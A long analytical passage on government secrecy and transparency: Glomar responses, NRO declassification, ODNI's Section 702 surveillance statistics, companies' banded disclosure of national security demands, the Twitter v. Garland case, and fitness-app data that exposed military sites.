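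A refusal to confirm or deny that records exist is called a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine while pretending to mine the seabed. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, asked for records of the agency's efforts to persuade news organizations not to report the story. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), an appeals court in Washington allowed such a response but required the agency to justify it publicly, in as much detail as possible, before a judge considered secret evidence. By the time the case returned to the court in 1981, the government had admitted the CIA's connection to the ship, and the judges let it withhold the remaining details.

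An agency's refusal to say whether it has records can fail in court once officials have publicly revealed the answer. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the American Civil Liberties Union had requested records about drone strikes, and the CIA would not say whether it had any. But President Obama and his counterterrorism adviser had discussed the strikes publicly, as had Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director. The appeals court found it implausible, after those statements, that the CIA had no interest in the subject, but it did not order the agency to release any documents. The CIA then acknowledged having records and withheld nearly all of them, with the courts' approval.

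Only the government's own statements count as official acknowledgment, so even accurate newspaper reports do not qualify. If something as large as a state AGI project could be hidden at all, the government could refuse to confirm a particular site or supplier even after reporters had found it. It would lose that option once a president had publicly confirmed the site or supplier.

### Whether the first admission led to the rest

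Richard Helms, the CIA's director until 1973, opposed admitting the NRO's existence because of what he called the "slippery slope," according to John McLucas, who ran the office at the time. Helms expected one harmless disclosure to lead eventually to damaging ones. The later record, much of it in Richelson (2012), *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations*, shows how much officials went on to admit:

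| Year | What officials admitted | How secret or current it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Satellites take photographs | Widely known |
| 1992 | The NRO exists | In newspapers since 1971 |
| 1995 | Images and technical details from three early programs | Last flight in 1972 |
| 1995–96 | Satellites also intercept signals | In use since the early 1960s |
| 1996 | Which launches carry NRO satellites | Outsiders could usually tell |
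| 2008 | Locations of five ground stations | Mostly known for years |
| 2011 | Details of two later camera programs | Ended in 1984 and 1986 |
| 2012 | Details of QUILL, a radar satellite | Flew once, in 1964 |

Helms was right that more would follow, and Allen was right that questions about photographs would lead to signals, although that took about seventeen years. Neither the 1978 admission nor the 1992 one led immediately to details of any satellite, and the details released later concerned programs that had ended 22 to 48 years earlier. (Richelson's table gives QUILL's interval as 38 years, but his dates make it 48.) The NRO's proposal to open its later camera programs took fourteen years to succeed, partly because some images were sharper than commercial satellites could take. Officials also refused to release pictures of Israel.

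QUILL is the best evidence for Helms's view. The NRO gave a Glomar response to a request for the QUILL records in 1999. After another request in 2009, the office learned that it could not legally keep the material classified and began the process that led to its release. An outsider with a legal right to request records had forced the NRO to reveal details of a secret satellite, though its only flight had been 45 years earlier.

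Officials were able to hold this line partly because of new laws. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) won an exemption from searching its operational files in response to information requests. Another statute, which the NRO has cited when refusing records, protects its organization and the names and number of its staff, much as the 1959 law protects the NSA's. The end of the Cold War also made disclosure less risky, so the NRO's experience is weaker evidence about what an admission would do during a tense rivalry. Carter's admission is better evidence because he made it while the Soviet Union was still the main target.

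Refusing to acknowledge the satellites had not protected their technical secrets. Before Carter's speech, William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, had sold Soviet intelligence the manual for the KH-11, a reconnaissance satellite whose existence the U.S. government had never admitted.

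## Yearly statistics on US surveillance

General Allen's 1975 count of the Americans on the NSA's watch lists was a one-time disclosure. The government now publishes dozens of figures on surveillance every year. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, started the series in June 2014, a year after Snowden's leaks. Congress required many of the figures in laws of 2015, 2017 and 2024. ODNI released the thirteenth edition, with figures for 2025, on 1 April 2026 (ODNI, 2026).

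Unlike the intelligence budget, which is in dollars, the surveillance statistics count targets, search terms and identities, and officials had to decide what each of these words covers. A reader who doesn't know their definitions can easily misunderstand what a figure measures.

### How officials count

Most of the disputed figures concern Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Once a year, the surveillance court approves the agencies' rules and the subjects they may pursue, but not the individual targets. The agencies also collect what Americans write to a target, and analysts can later search the collection for those Americans without a warrant. "Americans" here means what the law calls U.S. persons, which includes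 permanent residents, American companies and many associations.

ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) contains these totals, among many others:

| What officials counted | 2024 | 2025 | What adds one to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets | 291,824 | 349,823 | A foreign person, group or government |
| Terms for Americans, searched by the FBI | 5,518 | 7,413 | A distinct term, however often the FBI used it |
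| Terms for Americans, searched by the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center | 7,845 | 7,724 | A distinct term that an agency approved or used |
| NSA searches for Americans in metadata | 6,444 | 8,328 | Every search |
| Americans' identities the NSA revealed on request | 12,873 | 24,487 | One identity, which may be a company's |

If a man abroad uses two email addresses and a phone, the agencies count him as three targets until they learn that all three belong to him, then as one. ODNI defends this rule as a way to avoid understating the number of people under surveillance. The total can therefore fall when analysts link accounts to the same person, even if the agencies collect the same messages. Conversely, the total can undercount people because an organization with hundreds of members can be one target. The figure of 349,823 is an estimate, and the law requires only that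 officials make it in good faith.

The trend in the number of targets is easier to trust than the number itself, since ODNI says its method has not changed. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gave the total for 2017 as 129,080, so the number has grown by a factor of 2.7 in eight years. It rose by 58,000, or 20 percent, in 2025, after rising by 23,000, or 9 percent, in 2024, though ODNI describes the latest rise as in line with earlier ones.

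In April 2025 the court approved drug trafficking as a new subject for collection. Outsiders cannot tell from the total how many targets this added, because the agencies also pursue foreign governments, terrorists and weapons proliferators under Section 702, and ODNI does not publish a total for each subject. The total was about 33,000 higher than it would have been if it had grown by 9 percent again, but some of that excess may come from the other subjects.

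The figures on searches are harder to interpret. When analysts search the text of messages, officials count distinct terms, so an analyst who looks for one email address fifteen times adds one to the total. When NSA analysts search only metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, officials count every search, so the same fifteen searches add fifteen. The difference comes from the 2015 law, which requires the number of terms for text and the number of searches for metadata. The NSA counts all the terms it has approved, including any that analysts never use, while the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center count the terms their analysts have used. Some agencies store text and metadata together, so they report one number for both.

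None of these numbers is a count of people. One American can account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number, a phone number and several email addresses. FBI staff can also run many searches at once as a "batch job." If a batch has 50 terms and one of them belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans.

Starting with its figures for 2022, the FBI stopped counting repeated searches. This lowered that year's total by more than 40 percent, from at most about 204,000 to 119,383. The FBI had reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, or just under 3 million without duplicates, so the total fell by well over 90 percent in a year by either method.

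ODNI also publishes the share of Section 702 targets whose communications reach the FBI, which was 3.67 percent in 2024 and 3.02 percent in 2025. Multiplying each share by that year's total gives about 10,700 targets in 2024 and 10,600 in 2025. ODNI does not point out that the FBI's number therefore stayed about the same while the total grew by 58,000. Tenet worried about this kind of inference when he refused to publish the budget. This one probably helps the public more than it helps any rival, because it shows that the growth was in collection that FBI agents cannot search.

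### One intelligence report and thousands of identities

NSA analysts usually replace an American's identity in an intelligence report with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person." An official who receives the report and needs the identity can ask the NSA to reveal, or "unmask," it. The NSA unmasked 24,487 identities in 2025, up 90 percent from 12,873 in 2024. These totals alone don't show whether officials had become more interested in Americans.

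ODNI attributes the increase to a single intelligence report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure in the United States. If the NSA's other unmaskings stayed at their 2024 level, that report accounted for about 11,600 identities, or nearly half of the 2025 total. Many of these may have been companies or email addresses that the hackers attacked, since officials count both as identities. ODNI gives the same kind of explanation for 2023, when the total was 31,330.

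The number of NSA reports that masked an American's identity fell from 2,807 to 2,423, while the number that openly identified an American rose from 1,531 to 2,000. ODNI's summary mentions the jump in unmasking but not the increase in reports that openly identified Americans.

Similarly, about 1.9 million of the FBI's 3.4 million searches in 2021 came from large batches in which the bureau looked for possible victims of foreign hackers. When one item is this large, the total mostly measures that item, and officials must either explain the number or let the public misread it. By explaining the 2025 figure, ODNI let outsiders estimate the size of one classified report. That disclosure seems harmless, but ODNI warns that it often cannot explain a change without revealing something sensitive. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether the cause was one large operation or a general change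 in practice.

### Few targets and many records

Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 Congress replaced this program with a narrower one that required the agency to name a target. Phone companies then supplied records of the calls and texts of the target and everyone in contact with the target. For 2017 ODNI reported 40 targets and more than 534 million records.

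The official total of records can be roughly estimated from the number of targets. Suppose each target was in contact with 100 phone numbers, and each of those with 100 more. That makes about 10,000 numbers per target. If each number made or received 1,300 calls and texts in a year, the companies would hand over 13 million records per target, or 520 million for all 40 targets. The official total included duplicates, so the number of distinct calls was lower. The NSA suspended the program in August 2019 and deleted the records, and its legal authority expired in March 2020.

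The same pattern appears on a smaller scale under another part of the surveillance act, which lets the government obtain business records. In 2025 the court issued orders covering three targets, down from five in 2024, but the number of phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers the government collected under these orders rose from 63,260 to 268,369. That is about 89,000 identifiers per target, seven times as many as the year before. Anyone who saw only the number of targets would think the government had cut back.

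For business records, ODNI publishes the number of both targets and identifiers. For Section 702, it publishes the number of targets but not the total number of messages the agencies collect from them. A declassified court opinion from 2011 put the volume at more than 250 million internet communications a year, when there were probably far fewer targets than today. If a state AGI project published the number of its training runs but not their compute, the public would have the same difficulty judging its scale, since one run can use more compute than a hundred others.

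### The missing estimate for Americans

The government has never published how many Americans' communications it collects under Section 702. In 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall asked for an estimate of how many people in the United States the agencies had affected. The NSA's inspector general replied the next year, through a colleague, that his office lacked the capacity for the work and that the review would itself violate Americans' privacy. Members of the House asked for an estimate in 2016, and officials led them to expect one early the next year. In June 2017, Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that an accurate count was still not feasible.

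Coats had two reasons. An email address usually does not show its owner's nationality, so analysts would have to research people of no intelligence interest, which would intrude on them more than leaving their messages unread. The work would also take analysts away from foreign threats.

Critics answered that the NSA had already done something similar. In 2011, the surveillance court wanted to know how many purely domestic messages the agency was collecting by mistake, so NSA analysts reviewed a random sample of about 50,000 internet transactions and gave the judge an estimate. Privacy groups said they would accept a limited review because the public would gain more than the people in the sample would lose. In 2022, two Princeton computer scientists, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, proposed a cryptographic method that wouldn't require reading any messages. Internet companies often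 know roughly where their users are, and the method would let the companies and the agency calculate a total without showing each other their lists.

The privacy objection is strong against counting every message but weak against counting a sample. If 8 percent of the messages involve an American, a random sample of 10,000 would give the share to within about half a percentage point. Analysts would fail to identify some senders, but officials could publish a range that allows for this. They already make comparable guesses elsewhere in the annual report. When an analyst does not know whether a search term belongs to an American, officials count it according to a presumption in the agencies' rules.

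The objection about analysts' time is stronger if the government must repeat the work every year, but it could do so every few years instead. Officials may also have a reason they have not offered. Members of Congress who defend Section 702 describe it as surveillance of foreigners, and a large official estimate of the number of Americans affected would make that description harder to use. Outsiders cannot tell whether this influenced the refusals. An estimate would help a foreign spy very little, so security seems a weak reason to keep it secret.

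### FBI searches and the 2024 law

The 2015 law exempted the FBI from reporting its searches for Americans. The director of national intelligence declassified the figures anyway, beginning with those for 2021. The 2021 total, up to 3.4 million searches, appeared in April 2022. Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023, so lawmakers had the number when they debated renewing it.

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and added rules for the FBI. FBI staff must now deliberately choose to include Section 702 data in a search, write down a reason, and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also banned most searches whose only purpose is to find evidence of a crime, and ended the FBI's exemption from publishing its totals. A proposal to require a warrant failed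 in the House on a 212–212 tie.

The figures showed how many searches were at issue, but they were probably not the main cause of the law. The surveillance court had published opinions describing particular improper searches, including searches for people involved in protests, and it was easier to be angry about these than about a total. ODNI describes the rules as mostly codifying steps the FBI had already taken. The timing supports this, since searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023, before the law existed. They fell to 5,518 in the next reporting year, which ended in November 2024 and included several months under the new rules.

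In 2025 the total rose to 7,413 terms, a 34 percent increase that ODNI called slight. The law now also requires the FBI to break down the total. The FBI searched 786 terms mainly to protect the American concerned, such as a hacking victim, and 3,934 terms for Americans who were targets or subjects of its investigations. Almost 2,700 terms fall in neither group, partly because the FBI began recording these categories a month into the reporting year and left out searches whose purpose its staff were unsure about.

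### Searches missing from the count

The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026, and the government used the falling totals to argue for another renewal. Its fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, reported a 94 percent drop between 2022 and 2025. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said that more than 99 percent of the bureau's searches followed the rules, but a March 2026 fact sheet gave the figure as 98.9 percent.

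These claims covered only what the FBI had recorded as a search. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the program for a year but objected to filters that let analysts narrow a large set of results to one American's messages. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which relies on reports in *The New York Times* and *Wired*, the court regarded this as a search of that person. Analysts had been filtering results this way without the approvals, written reasons and records that the 2024 law requires. The Homeland Security Newswire commentary *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* concludes that the agencies could leave these searches out of the annual count.

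ODNI released the 2025 figures two weeks after the ruling without mentioning it. Nobody outside the government knows how many filtered searches there were, so the true total could be slightly above 7,413 or many times higher. The drop since 2022 may still be real, because analysts may have used the filters in earlier years too. But some analysts may have switched to filters because the new rules made ordinary searches more trouble, and the published figures don't show whether that happened.

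Officials have published the statistics every year since 2014, even before the law required it, but the ruling that called those statistics into question is still secret. The law gave officials 180 days to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions, and they missed the deadline of 13 September. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the ruling's release in October.

### The renewal that failed

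"Nearly 350,000 targets" became a standard description of Section 702 in the 2026 debate, and KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) used it to introduce the program to listeners. The figure helped explain why Americans who talk to foreigners might worry, but it did not settle whether the FBI should need a warrant, and the votes depended largely on other matters.

Kim's *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (2026) reports that in April the House rejected a five-year renewal and 20 Republicans then helped block an 18-month one. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have required lawyers to approve the FBI's searches for Americans, required a written justification for each search to be sent to ODNI, and made deliberate misuse a crime. It did not require a warrant. KIOS's *House extends a controversial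 spy tool* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency to win over members of his own party, and that the Senate's Republican leader had said he would not accept the ban. Congress passed a 45-day extension instead.

On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill. Six days later the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Democrats had refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to President Trump, was acting director of national intelligence. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

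The agencies kept collecting because the court's March order is valid for a year. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives its last day as 17 March 2027. In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees urged Congress to renew the law before the newly elected members arrived, while Wyden held out for major reforms. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, describes how supporters tried to add the renewal to the annual defense bill over the opposition of more than 25 civil society groups. Congress had not decided by then.

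Jay Clayton, the current director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Outsiders can't check this, because ODNI doesn't publish that number. ODNI does publish the number of targets, but if it keeps to its usual schedule, it will release the 2026 figure in the spring of 2027, probably after the court's order has expired.

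## Surveillance figures given in bands

ODNI's yearly total of Section 702 targets covers every phone and internet service, so it doesn't show how much of the surveillance involves a particular service, such as Gmail or iCloud. Google and Apple know the figures for their own customers, but federal law lets them publish those figures only in bands, such as 0 to 499.

*Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023), the appeals court ruling that upheld these limits, describes two kinds of secret demand. The FBI can send a company a national security letter to obtain subscriber details and records of who contacted whom, but not the content of messages. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also demand that content. Both usually bar the company from telling anyone. The government extends the ban to totals, since a company that reports receiving exactly one letter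 has disclosed that letter's existence.

### From a negotiated deal to a law

In June 2013, just after the first Snowden stories, Google asked for permission to publish its totals. It then petitioned the surveillance court. EFF, a digital rights group, records that Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn filed similar requests.

That summer the government offered companies two choices. A company could publish a single total for all the demands it received, including ordinary criminal ones, in bands of 1,000. Or it could publish its exact number of criminal demands and a band for national security letters, but nothing about FISA. The government had a good reason not to allow both. If a company reported a total of 12,000 to 12,999 and 11,700 criminal demands, anyone could subtract and learn that it had received between 300 and 1,299 national security demands.

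The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014), filed with the surveillance court on 27 January, contains a letter setting out better terms for the five companies, which then dropped their cases. They could now report the exact number of criminal demands, and could report secret demands either by category in bands of 1,000 or as a single total in bands of 250.

Congress wrote these options into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 and added two more. The US Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019) lets a company use one of four structures:

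| Band width | Categories | Period covered | Delay before publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Letters, content orders and non-content orders, with some non-content figures split by legal authority | Six months | 180 days for FISA orders, none for letters |
| 500 | Letters, content orders and non-content orders | Six months | 180 days for FISA orders, none for letters |
| 250 | Everything pooled | Six months | None |
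| 100 | Everything pooled | One year | At least one year |

In each structure a company gives one band for the demands and another for the "customer selectors" they target, which are identifiers such as email addresses. (Companies usually call these accounts.)

A company that reports in narrower bands has to leave out other information. If it uses bands of 250, it can't break the total down by category, so a reader who sees 500 to 749 can't tell whether the government wanted names and addresses or the text of people's emails. If it uses bands of 100, it also can't publish current figures.

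The delay protects ongoing investigations, but it can also make figures arrive too late to be useful. Apple could not publish its FISA figures for the second half of 2025 until the end of June 2026, after Congress had voted on Section 702 and let the law lapse.

Under the two structures with separate categories, a longer delay of 540 days applies to the first order for a new product. The 2014 letter had set it at two years. If a company launched a messaging service and its FISA figures immediately rose, an outsider might guess that the government could already collect from it. That is closer to revealing a technique than revealing scale, because it shows what the government can intercept.

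### What readers can learn from the bands

Apple and Google have published these figures, among others, for six-month periods:

| Company and period | Type of demand | Demands | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, July–December 2025 | FISA, content | 500–999 | 77,500–77,999 |
| Apple, July–December 2025 | FISA, non-content | 500–999 | 61,500–61,999 |
| Apple, July–December 2025 | National security letters | 0–499 | 1,500–1,999 |
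| Google, July–December 2023 | FISA, content | 0–499 | 118,000–118,499 |
| Google, July–December 2023 | National security letters | 500–999 | 2,000–2,499 |

A band of 500 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.4 percent in a number as large as Google's 118,000 accounts, but it reveals little about the number of Google's content orders, which could be anywhere from one to 499.

Readers can also divide one band by another to estimate the average number of accounts per order. Apple's American content orders covered an average of 77 to 156 accounts each. For the same six months, Apple reported 2,000 to 2,499 content warrants from Britain, covering 2,000 to 2,499 accounts, or roughly one account per warrant. The American average is probably so high because a single Section 702 directive can cover many targets. The number of accounts is therefore a much better guide to the scale of the surveillance than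 the number of orders, although SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft as cautioning that one person may have several accounts.

A series of bands shows the trend. Google's content accounts grew at least 47-fold between the first half of 2009 and the second half of 2023. In Apple's history of its figures, content accounts rose from 34,500–34,999 in the second half of 2022 to 50,500–50,999 in the first half of 2023, an increase of 44 to 48 percent, which is precise enough for a reporter to ask what happened.

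Small changes can look larger than they are when a number crosses a boundary. Apple's content accounts moved down a band in the first half of 2025, from 76,000–76,499 to 75,500–75,999, but the true fall could have been anywhere from 1 to 999 accounts. A number that skips a whole band must have changed by at least 501. Fortune (2017) reported such a jump at Microsoft, from 0–499 content orders in the second half of 2015 to 1,000–1,499 in the first half of 2016. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Updates Foreign Surveillance Request Count* describes how Microsoft later corrected the 2016 figure to 0–499. The only public sign of the error had been a fall of about 5,500 in the number of affected accounts over the same period.

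A change in counting rules can affect the figures more than the width of the bands does. Until the end of 2017 Apple reported a single pooled total, the last of which was at least 16,005 requests. In the next half-year it reported national security letters and two kinds of FISA order separately, each below 500, so the total was at most 1,497. The total fell by more than 90 percent because Apple had started counting each order once, not because the government had cut its demands. The number of accounts Apple reported went up.

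### Intersecting two bands

Outsiders can narrow a band by comparing it with a second band for the same events. Suppose a company uses the pooled structure and reports 250–499 demands for each half of a year, so its total for the year is between 500 and 998. If it also reports the whole year under the fourth structure, in the band 900–999, then it must have received at least 401 demands in each half.

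The two reports together put the total between 900 and 998. Neither half-year figure can exceed 499, so each must be at least 401 (900 minus 499). Both reports followed the rules, but together they reduced the possible values for each half-year from 250 to 99.

The law guards against this by limiting companies to "one of the following structures," but it does not clearly stop a company from switching later. A company that reported two half-years in pooled bands could perhaps switch to the annual structure and, after the one-year delay, publish a band for the same year.

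The bands also narrow when the FBI lifts the ban on disclosing a letter. The company can then publish the letter, and its band for that period can no longer start at zero. The Verge's *Google publishes eight secret data requests from the FBI* (2016) reports that Google changed one band from 0–499 to 1–499 for this reason. Google's band for the second half of 2021 now starts at 11. Lifting a ban can take years, and a letter that Google received in April 2011 stayed secret until August 2024.

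### Zero and the warrant canary

The lowest band in every structure starts at zero. Bress and VanDyke give the example of a company that has received one content order, three non-content orders and no letters. It must report 0–499 for all three. If the lowest band started at one, the company would have to leave out the letters or report zero, and either would show that the FBI had sent none. The US Code's *War and National Defense* similarly requires the government to give a few of its own annual estimates as "fewer than 500" when they are that small.

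But the 2015 law covers only companies "subject to a nondisclosure requirement." A company that has never received a secret demand is under no such requirement, so the law does not appear to stop it from saying so. Such a statement is called a warrant canary, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas. It works as a band that contains only zero. If the company drops the statement from a later report, readers can infer that it has received at least one demand since the last report that included the statement.

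Warrant canaries weaken the protection of the lowest band. If companies that have received no demands say so, a small company that starts reporting 0–499 has probably received at least one. This is not certain, because a cautious lawyer may delete a canary for other reasons. Once a canary has been deleted, it also gives no information about how many more demands arrive.

A company that receives thousands of demands can still say that it has received none of a particular kind. Apple's reports include the sentence "To date, Apple has not received any orders for bulk data." Customers learn more from that sentence than they could from any band about whether the government takes everyone's records at once. Apple does not explain how the sentence fits with the rules on reporting zero, but the law lets the government and a company agree on other forms of disclosure.

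### Twitter's lawsuit

Twitter (now X) was not one of the five companies that negotiated the 2014 deal, but the government applied the same limits to it. On 1 April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the second half of 2013. The company wanted to publish exact numbers, including any zeros, along with figures in bands of 100 starting at 1–99 and pooled figures in bands of 25 starting at 1–24.

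In September the FBI replied that the numbers were classified. It would let Twitter say that the demands affected "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of its users, but it objected to actual fractions and percentages, which anyone who knew the number of users could convert into a count.

Twitter sued the next month, arguing that the government had classified the numbers improperly and was violating the company's freedom of speech. Twitter also wanted the protections that the Supreme Court gave film distributors in 1965, which require a censor to go to court quickly and prove its case. It also wanted its outside lawyer, who had passed a background check, to see the classified evidence.

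The government's main witness was Jay Tabb, the head of the FBI's National Security Branch. He argued that exact figures would show adversaries whether the government's interest in a platform was growing, whether it was collecting messages or only records about them, and whether it had ever used a particular type of order there. They could then switch from watched services to others. He added that if Twitter won, other companies would publish exact figures too, and adversaries could compare them.

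On 6 March 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the government. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a limit on speech, and found that the government had shown the limit was closely fitted to a compelling interest. They said their reasoning depended "principally" on classified declarations, which neither Twitter's lawyers nor the public could read. Judge VanDyke would have reached the same result from the unclassified evidence alone. The court also held that the 1965 protections didn't apply, because Twitter had learned the information from the government in confidence.

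EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference." The numbers were more than nine years old by then, and under the 2015 law, a one-year delay is enough to publish figures in bands of 100. The trial judge had accepted that even old totals could cause serious harm, but her reasons were also in the classified declarations.

X asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the 1965 protections and a stricter test should apply, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. The court refused to hear the case on 8 January 2024. Raymond (2024), in *US Supreme Court rejects X Corp's surveillance disclosure challenge*, reports that X had called it "critical" that the justices set clear standards. The refusal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place, but it does not mean that the justices agreed with it.

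### Small companies and large ones

Tabb's argument is strongest for small companies. If an encrypted email service with 10,000 users reported zero demands for three years, a spy would have some reason to think it was a safe place to talk. If the number rose to one soon after he and a contact joined, he might suspect that the government had found them. Twitter's proposed band of 1–24 would warn him just as well, because he mainly wants to know whether the number is zero.

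Because of this protection, the service's other users can't tell from a reported band of 0–499 whether the government has targeted nobody or one user in twenty.

The argument is weak for Google's 118,000 accounts. A spy who reads 118,000–118,499 already knows that the government collects from Gmail on a large scale, and the exact number would not help him decide whether to use Gmail. The published bands also reveal the first thing Tabb wanted to hide, because they show Google's and Apple's figures growing. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) argues that finer numbers would tell targets nothing new unless someone linked them to letters naming the accounts. That is true for accounts at a very large company but not at the small email service.

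The government still has a reasonable case for hiding Google's exact number of orders, because there are fewer than 500 content orders and a single new one could matter if it were the first of its type. Tabb's point about comparing companies also has some merit, but mainly for those in the lowest band. Adversaries can already rank the largest companies by the number of accounts affected. But they can't tell which of the companies reporting 0–499 have received no orders, and they would look for a safe service among those.

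### Bands that widen with the number

A band of fixed width protects small numbers much more than large ones. Adding random noise of the same size to every company's figure would have the same drawback. Reporting only the order of magnitude, in bands such as 1,000–9,999 and 10,000–99,999, would keep the uncertainty at a factor of ten for every company.

In these bands, Google's content accounts would have stayed at 10,000–99,999 from the second half of 2011 to the second half of 2021, while the true number grew more than ninefold. In the next half-year, growth of only about 8 percent would have moved them up to 100,000–999,999, which would have looked to a customer like a sudden surge.

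A band this wide would be useful for a number that could be ten or a hundred times larger or smaller than people think. Such bands would have shown most of the fall in the FBI's searches for Americans, from millions in 2021 to thousands in 2024. They may also suit AI compute, if it grows tenfold every few years. But they would have added nothing to the debate over the nuclear stockpile, because outsiders had already estimated its size to within a few percent, and the band 1,000–9,999 covers every total from 2009 to 2023.

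The strongest candidate for publication in a band is the number of Americans whose communications the government collects under Section 702, which officials have refused to estimate since 2011. Voters don't know whether it is in the tens of thousands or the millions. If officials published a band such as 1 million to 9,999,999, voters would know, and no American could use it to work out whether the government had collected their own messages.

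## Public data that exposed secrets by accident

Government lawyers consider what readers could work out from a band before a company publishes it, but most public data gets no such review because nobody regards it as sensitive. Outsiders have used exercise routes to map military bases, serial numbers to count an enemy's tanks, and share prices to identify an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb. Computer scientists have also shown how a large set of individually harmless totals can expose the records behind them.

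### Exercise routes that outlined bases

Strava is an app that runners and cyclists use to record their routes by GPS. On 1 November 2017 the company announced a new version of its global heat map, which adds up members' routes and draws the busiest ones brightest. According to road.cc, the map combined more than 1 billion activities by over 10 million people, with 3 trillion position readings. Huebsch gives 13 trillion readings in *Strava’s new heat map uses 27 billion km of data*.

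Strava's exercise map showed no names, and almost three months passed before anyone pointed out that it revealed military bases. On 27 January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a student in Sydney who followed the war in Syria, wrote on Twitter that US bases were "clearly identifiable and mappable." Fortune (2018) explained that so many people in North America and Europe record their exercise that the lines there are hard to interpret, but in a war zone almost the only people with fitness trackers were soldiers and aid workers. WGBH (2018) described how their outposts showed up brightly against the dark country around them.

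Soldiers on a small base tend to run laps inside the fence, so their combined routes on a fitness-tracking map trace its perimeter, and their shorter trips trace the roads between buildings. FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map* quotes a *Guardian* report that one such map revealed the internal layout of a large base that did not appear on Google's or Apple's satellite maps. Satellite images had already revealed most of the other sites, but they do not show which paths the soldiers use.

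Removing names protects a person whose route might embarrass him, but the Pentagon needed to protect places, which the routes still show.

Adding up the routes failed for a different reason. Strava had combined a billion activities, but the brightness at any spot depended only on the activities that crossed it, so the heat map was millions of separate totals, many covering one or two people. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) points out that a single soldier's patrol path would appear alongside the millions of jogs in Central Park.

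In March 2018 Strava began leaving routes that very few people had used out of its public heatmap. This hides a lone soldier's route, but not a base where a hundred soldiers jog around the same fence.

### The Pentagon's rule and the cases since

A second fitness app, Polar, exposed people as well as places. In July, Bellingcat's *After Strava, Polar is Revealing the Homes of Soldiers and Spies* (2018) described how its investigators had collected the workouts of nearly 6,500 Polar users who had exercised at more than 200 sensitive sites. Because the app also showed each user's other workouts, the investigators could often see where a person lived.

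On 3 August the deputy defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, prohibited defense personnel from using location features on any device, private or official, in "operational areas." Garamone (2018), in *New DoD policy bars GPS-enabled devices in deployed settings*, explains that the ban covers everyone on deployment, while commanders decide about other places. Bertuca (2018), in *DOD bans geolocation apps in operational areas*, quotes the advice to "consider the inherent risks" in those other places. Baldor (2018), in *Pentagon restricts use of fitness trackers, other devices*, notes that the order did not ban the devices themselves. It therefore works only if thousands of people turn location features off and keep them off.

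Many didn't, in the American forces or elsewhere. The French newspaper *Le Monde* has published the most thorough investigations:

- In October 2024 it followed world leaders' movements through the Strava accounts of their bodyguards. Outside reports that it had identified 12 French, 26 American and 6 Russian guards. The US Secret Service told the newspaper that it did not believe its protection had suffered, according to Fortune (2024).
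- In January 2025 it reported that the crews of French nuclear submarines had given away information about their patrols, as Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *French submarine crew accidentally leak sensitive information through Strava app*, recounts.
- In March 2026 it located the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* from a sailor's run.

Gaps in the submarine crews' Strava records suggested when they were on patrol. The EurAsian Times describes one man who logged 16 workouts in January 2023, ran beside the moored submarines on 3 February, and then recorded nothing until 25 March. Two of his colleagues stopped and started at about the same times, which suggests a patrol of roughly seven weeks. One of the men later joked online about spending more than two and a half months in a box. That confirms he was away but doesn't match the dates, so the estimate may be off by several weeks.

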